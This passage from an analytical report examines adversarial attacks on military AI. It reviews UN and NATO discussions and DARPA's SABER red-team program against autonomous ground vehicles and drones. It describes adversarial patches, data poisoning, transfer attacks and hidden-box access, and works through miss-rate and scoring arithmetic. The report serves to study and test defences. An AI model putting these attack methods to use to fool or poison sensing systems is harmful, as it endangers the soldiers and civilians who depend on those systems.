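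However, the totals leave out timing and choice of target, which can make even an attack that rarely works very harmful. The analysts' errors would be scattered across the war, but the enemy could time all three of the errors it causes for the day before a ceasefire. It could also choose targets whose destruction would bring another country into the war.

Even rare attacks also make investigations harder. Danks pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that a system may not keep the original image, so a government that hits a bus may be unable to prove that someone fooled its software. Another government could bomb a bus deliberately and claim that someone had fooled its AI. That excuse would be more believable because such attacks are possible, even if nobody had ever carried one out.

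### The UN debate since 2024

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which broadened its discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons and invited governments and others to give their views. UNIDIR responded in 2025 with *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, a submission by six researchers, including Persi Paoli, Afina and Puscas. They devote one sentence of the executive summary to deliberate attacks, saying that weak cybersecurity exposes AI to them and calling for strict protection. They give more space to miscalculation, arms races, armed groups and decisions made too quickly.

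They also say AI could help commanders follow the law, for example by preparing detailed assessments of whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. This use would make deception more serious, because a legal assessment shaped by the same false data as the target list will not catch the error. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that the opacity of AI systems can hinder investigations into alleged war crimes.

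Their ten-step plan includes regular talks at the UN, measures to build confidence between states, repeated legal reviews of AI systems, and better training and data standards within each country. Most of these steps would also help against ordinary failures, which is an advantage when nobody knows how common attacks will be.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, takes a similar position. In a foreword to its *Responsible by Design* (2025), the Dutch foreign and defense ministers write that AI's skill at finding patterns can become a weakness when the training data doesn't match conditions on the ground or when "malicious actors successfully manipulate algorithmic vulnerabilities". Holland Michel had paired the same two dangers four years earlier.

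The commission mainly argues that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start. Guarding against deception would then mean deciding early who labels the data, which sensors can check each other, and how operators will notice that something is wrong. These choices cost much less before an army buys a fleet of drones than afterward. GC REAIM also proposes red lines on the use of AI in nuclear decisions, where even a very small chance of deception may be too much.

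The Dutch government was involved in much of this work. It helped pay for both of UNIDIR's main reports, its defense ministry took part in the aircraft study, and its foreign ministry created the commission, which Persi Paoli and Afina also advised. These sources are therefore not independent confirmations of the concern they share, though that concern may well be justified.

UNIDIR has pursued confidence-building measures more consistently than any other remedy. Puscas didn't propose specific measures in 2023 because governments were supposed to develop them in the next stage of the project. One obvious candidate is a hotline between neighboring states with a contested border. If a drone strayed across, the state that owned it could immediately explain that it was lost, without first finding out whether bad data or an enemy had caused the error.

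## NATO science panels on robustness

UNIDIR's researchers grouped enemy deception with ordinary error because either could kill civilians. Some researchers working through NATO also treat the two together, but for an engineering reason. An army wants its target-recognition software to be what engineers call robust, meaning that it keeps working despite fog, a scratched lens or paint applied by an enemy.

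### How the panels work

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) brings together researchers from member states, which mostly pay for their own researchers' work. Its Information Systems Technology (IST) panel is one of seven technical groups, according to MITRE. Tien Pham, an AI assurance specialist at MITRE, sits on the panel and supports the American representatives. In its review of 2024, the STO reported that its shared research program has grown as national priorities and military needs have changed.

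A panel usually starts with an exploratory team, which spends up to a year deciding whether a subject deserves more work. A task group may then study it for about three years and publish a technical report. MITRE describes two exploratory teams on AI, one on adopting it and the other on its security. Panels also hold symposia, where researchers present their own papers.

The panels' results are published under NATO's name but do not commit the alliance to anything. A label such as STO-MP-IST-190-17 only identifies a paper as the seventeenth in the proceedings of the IST panel's activity 190. Even NATO STO's *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022), a review of the organization's AI research from 2010 to 2021, has a disclaimer that it is not the official position of NATO or any government.

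NATO's member governments approve its policy texts, and they can agree to test AI without agreeing on how likely an enemy is to fool it. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO called for the main elements of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, which would use test centers affiliated with DIANA, its program for developing new defense technology. NATO also called for monitoring AI trends, including how potential adversaries use the technology.

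### One danger among six

IST-190 was a 2021 symposium on AI in hybrid military operations, which combine armed force with means such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Sharp and colleagues won its best-paper award for *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*. They list six kinds of conditions that a military system must withstand, only one of which is hostile action.

A list like this is useful for deciding where to spend money. Suppose 80 percent of a drone's looks at enemy trucks come in clear weather, when its software misses 5 percent of them. Another 15 percent come in haze, when it misses 20 percent, and 5 percent are of trucks with adversarial patches, when it misses 60 percent. The overall miss rate is

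0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.10

Haze and patches each account for three of the ten percentage points, so the air force should start with whichever is cheaper to fix.

But haze doesn't become more common because it works, and patches might. If the enemy notices that patched trucks survive and puts patches on half of them, the shares might become 40 percent clear, 10 percent haze and 50 percent patched. The miss rate would then be

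0.40 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.34

The frequency of attacks therefore depends partly on how well the software resists them.

Sharp and colleagues connect robustness to a system's availability and integrity, two of the three categories that Lohn used for computer security. The two can conflict. A system could protect its integrity by refusing to judge any image that looks suspicious. If it refuses 90 percent of patched images and 2 percent of ordinary ones, then among 10,000 images, 10 of them patched, it will refuse 9 patched images and about 200 ordinary ones. Analysts could look through those 209 images, but the refusals would be a bigger problem for a drone that has to steer by the images, and causing them might be enough for an enemy.

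The paper also predicts that accountability will become a requirement. Commanders would have to document why a system recommended a particular action based on particular sensor data, and for complex systems this documentation could reach "non-human" complexity. Such records would help investigators after a strike on a bus that software had mistaken for a troop carrier, but they would help less when the software missed a hidden truck, because it would have made no recommendation to document. To find that error, the army would also have to keep the images in which the software found nothing.

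### What a robustness score leaves out

Sharp and colleagues also survey ways of measuring robustness. One common measure in the wider field is the smallest change that makes a model give a wrong answer:

r = the smallest e at which changing each input by no more than e can change the label

Researchers average r over many test pictures, and a higher average means a more robust model. The simple truck classifier described earlier had 3,072 inputs, weights with an average size of 0.01, and a score of 0.5 for a picture of a truck. For that picture,

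r = 0.5 / (0.01 × 3,072) ≈ 0.016

which is about four of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

This describes an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, not a crew with a patch. Take two classifiers that both give the picture a score of 0.5:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3,072, each of size 0.01 | 306 of size 0.1, the rest zero |
| Smallest change to every input (r) | 0.016 | 0.016 |
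| Pixels a patch must cover | 17 | 2 |

The last row assumes that the patch can move each value it covers across the full range from 0 to 1. Each pixel has three values, so against classifier A a pixel can lower the score by at most 0.03, and 17 pixels can lower it by 0.51. Classifier B relies on only 102 pixels, each of which can lower the score by 0.3, so two are enough. The classifiers are equally robust by this measure, but B is far easier to fool with a patch.

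The value r is no better at predicting how a model will handle weather. If haze mixes 20 percent white into a picture, a pixel with a value of 0.3 rises to 0.44. That is almost nine times the change considered dangerous under r, yet the model may still recognize the truck, because haze doesn't shift each pixel in the most harmful direction. A model with a very low r can therefore work well in haze where a model with a higher r fails.

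The value of r also does not depend on whether the enemy has the model or can get onto the truck's roof, or on what the army loses if the software is wrong. An army could test for some of these factors by putting patches on real vehicles and flying over them, using patches made by people who have only as much information as an enemy would. That costs far more than calculating r, which needs only a computer and some pictures.

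Researchers from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military, also wrote about the gaps between academic attacks and what matters to armed forces. Military researchers were therefore familiar with the concern before RAND published its field test.

### A threat "underestimated"

In June 2022, Elie Alhajjar, a mathematician at West Point and a researcher at the Army Cyber Institute, gave NATO readers a more worried account in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar 2022). He wrote the essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, which is accredited by NATO but run and funded by a group of member states.

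Alhajjar argues that machine learning was not designed to compete with intelligent opponents. It is hard to predict when an attack could occur, because the conditions that make one work are not intuitive. Even if people could estimate an attack's likelihood, they might not foresee how the system would respond, and each surprise makes a military encounter less stable. He writes that the armed forces and their suppliers had underestimated the problem for some time.

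Alhajjar's evidence is mostly civilian. He mentions a school bus that software classified as an ostrich, and he repeats Danks's overstatement of the stop-sign experiment. He also describes pictures of "randomly generated" noise that software identifies as objects. The researchers he cites used algorithms to search for those pictures, and Alhajjar himself later writes that such noise is far from random.

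He also cites game-playing programs that beat any human but can fail when someone slightly changes the rules. This example doesn't involve an attack, but it is good evidence that such systems cope badly with unfamiliar conditions. It therefore supports the broad view of robustness taken by Sharp and colleagues better than it supports a warning about enemies.

Alhajjar calls examples of the danger in defense "abundant" but gives only hypothetical ones. An autonomous weapon might mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, or software might classify an enemy fighter as a bird. His argument that an enemy would have the time and motive to prepare such attacks comes from Danks, whose commentary he cites twice. The essay therefore adds little independent support to the warnings of 2017 to 2020. RAND had not yet published its tests, so Alhajjar could not have considered them.

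Alhajjar's argument is stronger for spam filters. An attacker who knows which words a filter looks for can leave them out and get a malicious email into someone's inbox. The attacker writes the input directly, so the attack doesn't depend on a printer, camera angle or clear weather. Alhajjar's research included attacks on software that looks for intruders in network traffic. The sender has similar control there, but can't change the traffic so much that it stops doing what the sender wants. Someone who works on networks therefore has good reason to think these attacks practical. The IST panel covered machine learning for cyber defense in a separate 2022 technical report, and judgments about that field shouldn't be applied to tanks and drones without further evidence.

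Alhajjar's claim that a lack of robustness makes these systems "inadequate for real-world applications" is too sweeping, since the essay goes on to describe several already in use. Armed forces had used image recognition in Iraq and Syria, the US Air Force used AI to track when its planes needed maintenance, and the US Army used IBM's Watson to analyze shipping requests. An enemy has much less influence over a maintenance record than over the ground beneath a drone, so a system too fragile for one of these jobs may be good enough for another.

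Alhajjar recommends keeping people involved because they can recognize an attack and correct the system, though they can do this only if they notice the error. He also recommends adversarial training, for example on pictures of stop signs with stickers on them, but DARPA had already criticized this method as too narrow.

Finally, he advises NATO forces to be cautious about using new AI in critical operations, but he also wants the alliance to keep its strategic position while China and Russia invest heavily in military AI. These goals conflict. NATO could pursue both by adopting AI quickly where enemies have little control over the input and slowly where they have a lot, but the essay doesn't make this distinction.

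### No new kind of weakness

A later study comes close to contradicting Alhajjar. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worked with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist to examine how adversaries might counter military AI. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, concludes that military AI does not create new vulnerabilities "in kind" but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

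Whether these vulnerabilities are new in kind depends on how they are classified. Kunertova has a good case that they are not if they are classified by their effects. Armies have always hidden equipment, sent false signals and bribed the other side's clerks, and putting an adversarial patch on a truck is another way to hide it. The case is weaker if vulnerabilities are classified by how they work, because one pattern may fool every drone that runs the same software, whereas a thousand human lookouts would be unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

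A commander who sees adversarial attacks as only a new form of camouflage will rely on methods that already work against camouflage, such as a second sensor or a patrol. One who worries that the same attack could fool many drones at once will also want drones that run different models, which cost more to build and maintain.

Kunertova also argues that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear war, and that escalation will still depend on what happens on the ground. This fits UNIDIR's scenario of a drone that strikes civilian buses, where the other side reacts to the deaths and may not know or care that software was involved. Her argument is less of an answer to Danks, who worried about AI that distorts what leaders believe is happening on the ground. She acknowledges that misperception is possible and links it to AI's speed, its opacity and the physical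 infrastructure it needs.

One of her main conclusions is that winning this kind of war requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio and radar frequencies armies use to communicate and sense. An enemy who can jam a drone's radio link may not need to fool its software. The study used expert interviews, a private workshop in Washington, a scan of emerging trends and scenario modeling. These are reasonable ways to work out what an adversary might try, but they can't show how often those attempts would succeed.

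### The 2025 symposium

In October 2025 the IST panel held a symposium devoted to the subject in McLean, Virginia, IST-210, titled "AI Security and Assurance for Military Systems". Assurance means gathering evidence that a system will do what its users need, so the title again covers both attacks and ordinary failures.

The organizers invited expanded versions of selected symposium papers for a special issue of the NATO S&T Journal, scheduled for fall 2026. The guest editors came from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Canada's defense research agency, Lancaster University, a consulting firm and TNO, the Dutch organization behind the digital tests of patches on aircraft. They required substantial revisions and suggested adding new experiments, robustness assessments or a deeper discussion of limitations. Their call for papers doesn't mention field trials.

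Authors also needed their own authorities to clear the papers for public release. This is normal for defense research, but it affects what outsiders can conclude from the results. A government would have good reason to withhold a paper showing how to blind a drone it still flew. Suppose ten attack trials succeed and ten fail, and governments release one of the successes and six of the failures. A reader of the open literature would think that attacks work one time in seven, when they work half the time. The bias could also run the other way, since researchers often don't write up failed attacks.

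The better-known public tests on full-size vehicles, by RAND and by Du and colleagues, were not NATO work. In March 2026, Di, Cai and colleagues studied a pattern that covers an entire real vehicle in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* Full coverage gives the attacker more pixels to work with than a sheet on the roof and, unlike the sheet, leaves part of the pattern visible from any side. It is also harder to remove quickly and easier to notice.

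None of these tests involved a fielded military system, which is what DARPA planned to use in the exercises it announced in 2025.

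## DARPA's case for the SABER program, from 2025

In March 2025, DARPA asked companies to help it attack military robots, a year after it described how it had handed GARD's tools to the Pentagon. The 24-month program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), assembles a red team to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. Its manager is Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who came from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point.

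### Laboratory success as an upper bound

In its 2025 solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA accepts that researchers have fooled, poisoned and copied AI models in many ways, but points out that they mostly worked in controlled settings, with "pristine control" of the data and unrestricted access to the model. They rarely asked how an attacker would obtain the model's weights or get the attack to its target. They also tended to test single images, whereas a drone records a stream of images as the light, distance and angle change. DARPA concludes that this research gives "a large upper bound" on what attacks can achieve, and that nobody knows how close a real attack would come to it.

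The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an attack works 95 percent of the time in the laboratory, but only for someone who has the model. If an enemy has a 30 percent chance of getting the model, and the attack works 40 percent as often outdoors, its chance of success is

0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 0.11

The two added factors can't be larger than 1, so the result can't exceed the laboratory figure.

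That upper bound holds only for the attack the researchers tested, so it doesn't limit the overall danger. An enemy may have a better attack, or may try several. If he tries three independent methods, each with a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 49 percent. Laboratory scores also count a model's errors, and a few errors at the wrong moment could ruin a mission. Bastian seems to have had this in mind when he said, in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), that researchers hadn't fully explored how an enemy could "combine these things to cause real harm".

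On its *SABER* web page, DARPA says nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". DARPA was much more confident in 2019, when it announced GARD and called the attacks applicable to virtually any use of machine learning. The new position is better supported, but it is also convenient for an agency that wants to fund tests, since no existing study can refute a claim that the answer is unknown.

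DARPA has another reason to worry about exaggeration. The solicitation warns that published attacks may make the Pentagon less willing to adopt AI, a step DARPA considers essential. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said the Army needs to know it can trust unmanned ground vehicles before deploying them in large numbers alongside soldiers.

### Measuring the danger before paying for defenses

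GARD funded defenses and prohibited its teams from attacking military systems or inventing new attacks, whereas SABER funds both of those activities. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for prospective bidders, states that the program "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the program. Some of the publicity is less clear about this. Despite its headline, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes the contractors' work as assessing the weaknesses of military AI.

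There is a good case for measuring the effects of attacks first. An army with money for only one improvement might add a thermal camera to its drones, guard its training data more closely or keep a spare model in reserve. To choose sensibly, it needs to know which attacks would cause the most missions to fail. RAND's researchers made a similar point in 2022, when they urged the Pentagon to reproduce published attacks and see which ones mattered in the field.

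The Pentagon already tests its systems against ordinary hacking in six phases, ending with an adversarial assessment by a red team. In slides with the same title as the solicitation, Bastian (2025) showed that testing for attacks on AI had reached only the third phase, and that testers were still looking for weaknesses in isolation. The Pentagon also had no suitable testing ground and no guidelines for certifying an AI red team. The slides say that a capability for such testing "does not exist", while the solicitation says only that there is no "well-developed capability". The solicitation's claim is easier to defend, because Bastian had described Pentagon assessments of AI three years earlier.

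### What Bastian said in 2020 and 2022

Bastian's interest in measurement predates SABER. In 2020 he was one of seven authors, most of them from Army research centers, who introduced a working group on adversarial AI for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) described the group's purpose as developing new defenses and counted GARD as a success. It also said that experiments had shown attacks to be viable, but that their relation to real-world risk "requires quantification".

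They gave several reasons why published results might mislead. A small change in how engineers train a model can stop a poisoning attack that worked before, so a single success proves little. Some kinds of object are easier to attack than others, so a researcher who hand-picks examples can make an attack look stronger than it is. For some uses, such as network defense, an average success rate may be the wrong measure because one rare attack could be catastrophic. They were especially interested in whether attacks developed on one model transfer to another, since outsiders may not have access to a government's models. They also complained that most research on defenses protected only the model and not the rest of the pipeline, from data collection to deployment.

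Bastian (2022) sounded more certain about the enemy's abilities in a May 2022 briefing, *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, where he said that attacks were "well within the capability of a well-resourced adversary to mount". In his main experiment, on face recognition, the attacker computed small changes to pictures using a substitute model, whose design and training photographs differed from the target model's, and then fed the changed pictures to the target. Across 100,000 pairs of pictures, the changes substantially affected the target's accuracy.

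This is useful evidence that attacks can transfer between models. However, the two models had learned from separate parts of the same public collection of faces, and the attacker fed the altered pictures directly into the system. An enemy trying to fool an Army drone would probably have neither advantage.

Bastian also said in the briefing that not all AI systems raise strong concerns about adversarial attacks. He thought an enemy might have difficulty building a substitute for software that helps analysts follow propaganda, for example. He reported that checks on the incoming text, such as correcting misspellings, reduced attacks on this software by 74 percent, and that training it on altered text reduced them by 83 percent.

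In his 2025 slides, he said that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. This is consistent with what he said in 2022, because a government may have the skill and money to mount an attack that gains it nothing. But someone who heard only the briefing would have thought the danger was better established than it was. In the SIGNAL Media interview, Bastian said that research had been "overly focused on the model" and that there was no way to really quantify the real-world risks. Both complaints were already in the working group's paper.

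Bastian's views also overlap with those of Elie Alhajjar, the West Point mathematician who warned NATO readers about these attacks in 2022. The two had co-written a paper on attacks against software that detects network intruders, so their warnings aren't fully independent.

### The red team and its targets

SABER's red team can combine physical changes to the surroundings, computed attacks on the model, hacking, and electronic warfare, which uses radio and other emissions to interfere with sensors. Contractors develop these methods, and one contractor combines them into a single toolkit. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and research centers, then carries out the attacks. Other research teams supply the vehicles. These may not yet be in service, but DARPA wants ones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

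The solicitation gives the red team no advance access, such as passwords, model weights or a preinstalled backdoor. The answers to bidders, dated less than three weeks later, are somewhat looser. The team will get general information about each system and perhaps a stand-in to practice on. DARPA will also compare levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to "hidden-box" attacks, in which the attacker has only assumptions about how the model was trained or behaves.

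This comparison could be the most useful part of the program. If a team with the weights can halve a vehicle's speed and a team without them can't slow it at all, the Pentagon should guard the weights closely. If both teams halve it, keeping the weights secret protects the vehicle much less, as RAND's small test on public pictures had suggested.

In the first exercise, a ground vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to lower its average speed. One bidder, in a question to DARPA, named the target as RACER, DARPA's off-road driving program, and DARPA answered without correcting the name. RACER's technology is already fairly mature. DARPA reports that soldiers playing the enemy used RACER vehicles in a live exercise at the Army's National Training Center in November 2025.

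A test from 2023 gives a rough idea of how fast these vehicles travel. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), a dozen RACER vehicles made more than 55 runs and covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours. They reached about 25 miles an hour but averaged only 10, which is 360 seconds per mile. Suppose the red team makes a vehicle see one imaginary obstacle in each mile, and the vehicle stops for a minute each time. A mile then takes 420 seconds, and the average speed is

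3,600 / 420 ≈ 8.6 miles an hour

One false detection per mile might look excellent in a laboratory, but it slows the vehicle by 14 percent. Conversely, a pattern that fools the camera in every frame may not slow the vehicle at all if the laser sensor shows open ground. Unlike a detector's mean average precision (mAP), the vehicle's speed reflects both effects.

In the second exercise, the red team tries to make a drone fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The drone will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras, whereas the ground vehicle will probably also have laser sensors, radar and GPS. That gives the red team fewer sensors to fool. But the drone can approach from any direction, while the vehicle follows fairly predictable paths where an attacker can set up in advance. Bastian argues that because the two differ so much, methods that work on both should also apply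 to new systems.

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds what the contractors have built in the later ones. DARPA also plans to test how much it matters whether an attack is easy to notice, and to try poisoning the data used to retrain the vehicles' models. It doesn't promise the red team that the developers will train on the poisoned data, and a real enemy couldn't count on that either.

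DARPA excludes attacks that bypass the AI. The red team may hack into a vehicle and change its model or sensor data so that it steers the wrong way, but it may not hack into the steering directly. This rule isolates the danger that AI adds. It also leaves unanswered RAND's objection that someone who has already broken in has simpler and more destructive options. A two-week attack on a vehicle's vision would be of little use to a hacker who could stop the vehicle in ten minutes by ordinary means, but SABER wouldn't record that difference.

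The objection is weaker for the drone. Its developers are adding AI so that it can finish a mission after an enemy jams the link to its operator. If the developers succeed, jamming the link will no longer be enough to stop the drone, and the enemy will have more reason to attack the AI.

### Scoring an attack

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with one formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

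P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled from 0 to 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in a given exercise. A damaging, quick and cheap attack scores highest. DARPA wants the score to rise 10 percent above the baseline by the second experiment, 20 percent by the third and 40 percent by the fourth.

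Take weights of 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost. Suppose the baseline attack slows the vehicle from 10 miles an hour to 8, so that P is 0.8, and that T and C are both 0.5. The score is

1 / (0.48 + 0.10 + 0.10) ≈ 1.47

A 40 percent improvement would bring the total score to about 2.06. The red team could achieve this by slowing the vehicle to 4.8 miles an hour with the same time and money, or by leaving the speed at 8 and cutting both time and cost to less than 2 percent of their maximum. Both results would be bad for the Army, but they call for different responses. An expensive attack that badly slows one vehicle threatens the most important missions, while a nearly free attack that slows every vehicle by a fifth threatens the whole fleet. The Pentagon would therefore need to see the speed, time and cost figures as well as the total score.

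The formula can also reward doing nothing. If the red team stays at home, P is 1 and T and C are both 0, so with the same weights the score is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. That beats the baseline attack, which took a fifth off the vehicle's speed. An attack scores better than inaction only when

a × (1 − P) > b × T + c × C

or, in words, when the weighted damage is greater than the weighted time and cost. In the example the damage is 0.12 and the time and cost come to 0.20. DARPA can prevent this by choosing suitable weights and scales, and it said it would settle the scaling after seeing the baseline results.

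Bastian's slides also call the inverse of the score "a proxy measure for operational security risk". But the inverse falls as attacks get better. In the example, it drops from 0.68 to 0.49 as the danger to the vehicle grows. The score itself would be a more natural proxy.

DARPA's targets also create an awkward incentive, because they are for better attacks. If the vehicles proved very hard to fool, the program could miss its targets even though that would be the most reassuring result. A percentage target is a poor measure of the absolute danger, because a weak attack can improve by 40 percent and still be weak.

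### Contracts so far

DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 1, 2026. BAE Systems received $3,888,370, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), which reprints federal contract notices. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a second award from the same date for $4,699,075, which matches the $4.7 million contract with Lockheed Martin that Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

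The three contracts total about $12.6 million over roughly two years. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone. SABER will cost more than its three contracts, because that total excludes the government team and any contracts DARPA hasn't announced. However, DARPA did warn bidders that its budget was limited.

The BAE notice mentions "significant research uncertainties" to explain why the government will reimburse the company's costs instead of paying a fixed price, not to comment on the danger. DARPA has approved this arrangement for all its research contracts.

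If the 24 months began with the February awards, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. By early December 2026, the red team could have completed three of its four experiments against the ground vehicle. DARPA does not appear to have published results or a separate budget figure for SABER.

The public may never see much of what the red team finds. SABER's work goes up to the Secret level, everyone at the exercises needs a security clearance, and DARPA must approve any paper before publication. GARD's teams, by contrast, worked on public data and released their tools. SABER's secrecy is understandable, because adversaries would want to steal a toolkit that reliably defeats American vehicles. But it means outside analysts may have to keep citing RAND's Jeep and the Dutch team's digital patches even after the Pentagon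 has better evidence.

### What the exercises can settle

If the red team slows a vehicle outdoors without being given the model, it will have shown that such an attack can work against that vehicle. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the vehicle may be robust or the red team may not be good enough.

In some ways, the red team has an easier task than a real enemy would. It gets general information about its target and has up to nine months between experiments to learn from the last one. It sets up its attacks without being shot at, and it finds out whether each one worked, which a crew hiding from a drone usually can't do.

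The SABER team is at a disadvantage in other ways. An enemy government could spend years and far more money on the problem, recruit someone at the company that trains the model, and save its best attack for the first day of a war. DARPA also excludes techniques classified above Secret, which may include some of the best hacking methods the United States has. China or Russia would have no reason to follow a similar limit. DARPA will therefore learn what one capable team with a modest budget can do, and the Pentagon will have to judge separately how an enemy compares.

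The number of runs also matters. Suppose a drone completes 18 of 20 missions when nobody attacks it and 14 of 20 under attack. If the attack had no effect, chance would produce a drop at least that large about 12 percent of the time. If the red team divides a week of flights among several attacks and levels of access, it may have only a few flights for each combination. The working group had warned in 2020 against relying on single examples.

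The exercises also cover only two kinds of vehicle, which leaves out much of what armies use AI for, such as searching satellite pictures and planning supplies. The drone's reconnaissance missions are fairly close to what Project Maven's software was built to support, but its sensors and small onboard model are very different from a system that analysts use at a headquarters.

SABER also excludes generative models, such as language models. DARPA limited the program to models that classify or detect things because it expected them to be common in weapons soon. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that companies were already testing language models against attack but were neglecting the older kind of machine learning in battlefield systems. That was a sensible way to divide the work in 2025, but it means SABER will provide no evidence on hidden instructions in files that an intelligence analyst gives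 to a chatbot, one of the dangers in UNIDIR's 2023 report.

Any result will also go out of date. The developers may retrain a vehicle's model after the exercise, which could stop an attack from working or introduce a new weakness. DARPA therefore wants a process that the Pentagon can repeat, and it named the Pentagon's operational testing office and US Cyber Command among the organizations that might take over the process. Bastian's slides describe the eventual goal as an AI agent that receives information about a system and recommends which attacks to try. If the agent worked, testers could check a vehicle again after each major software update without assembling the whole red team.
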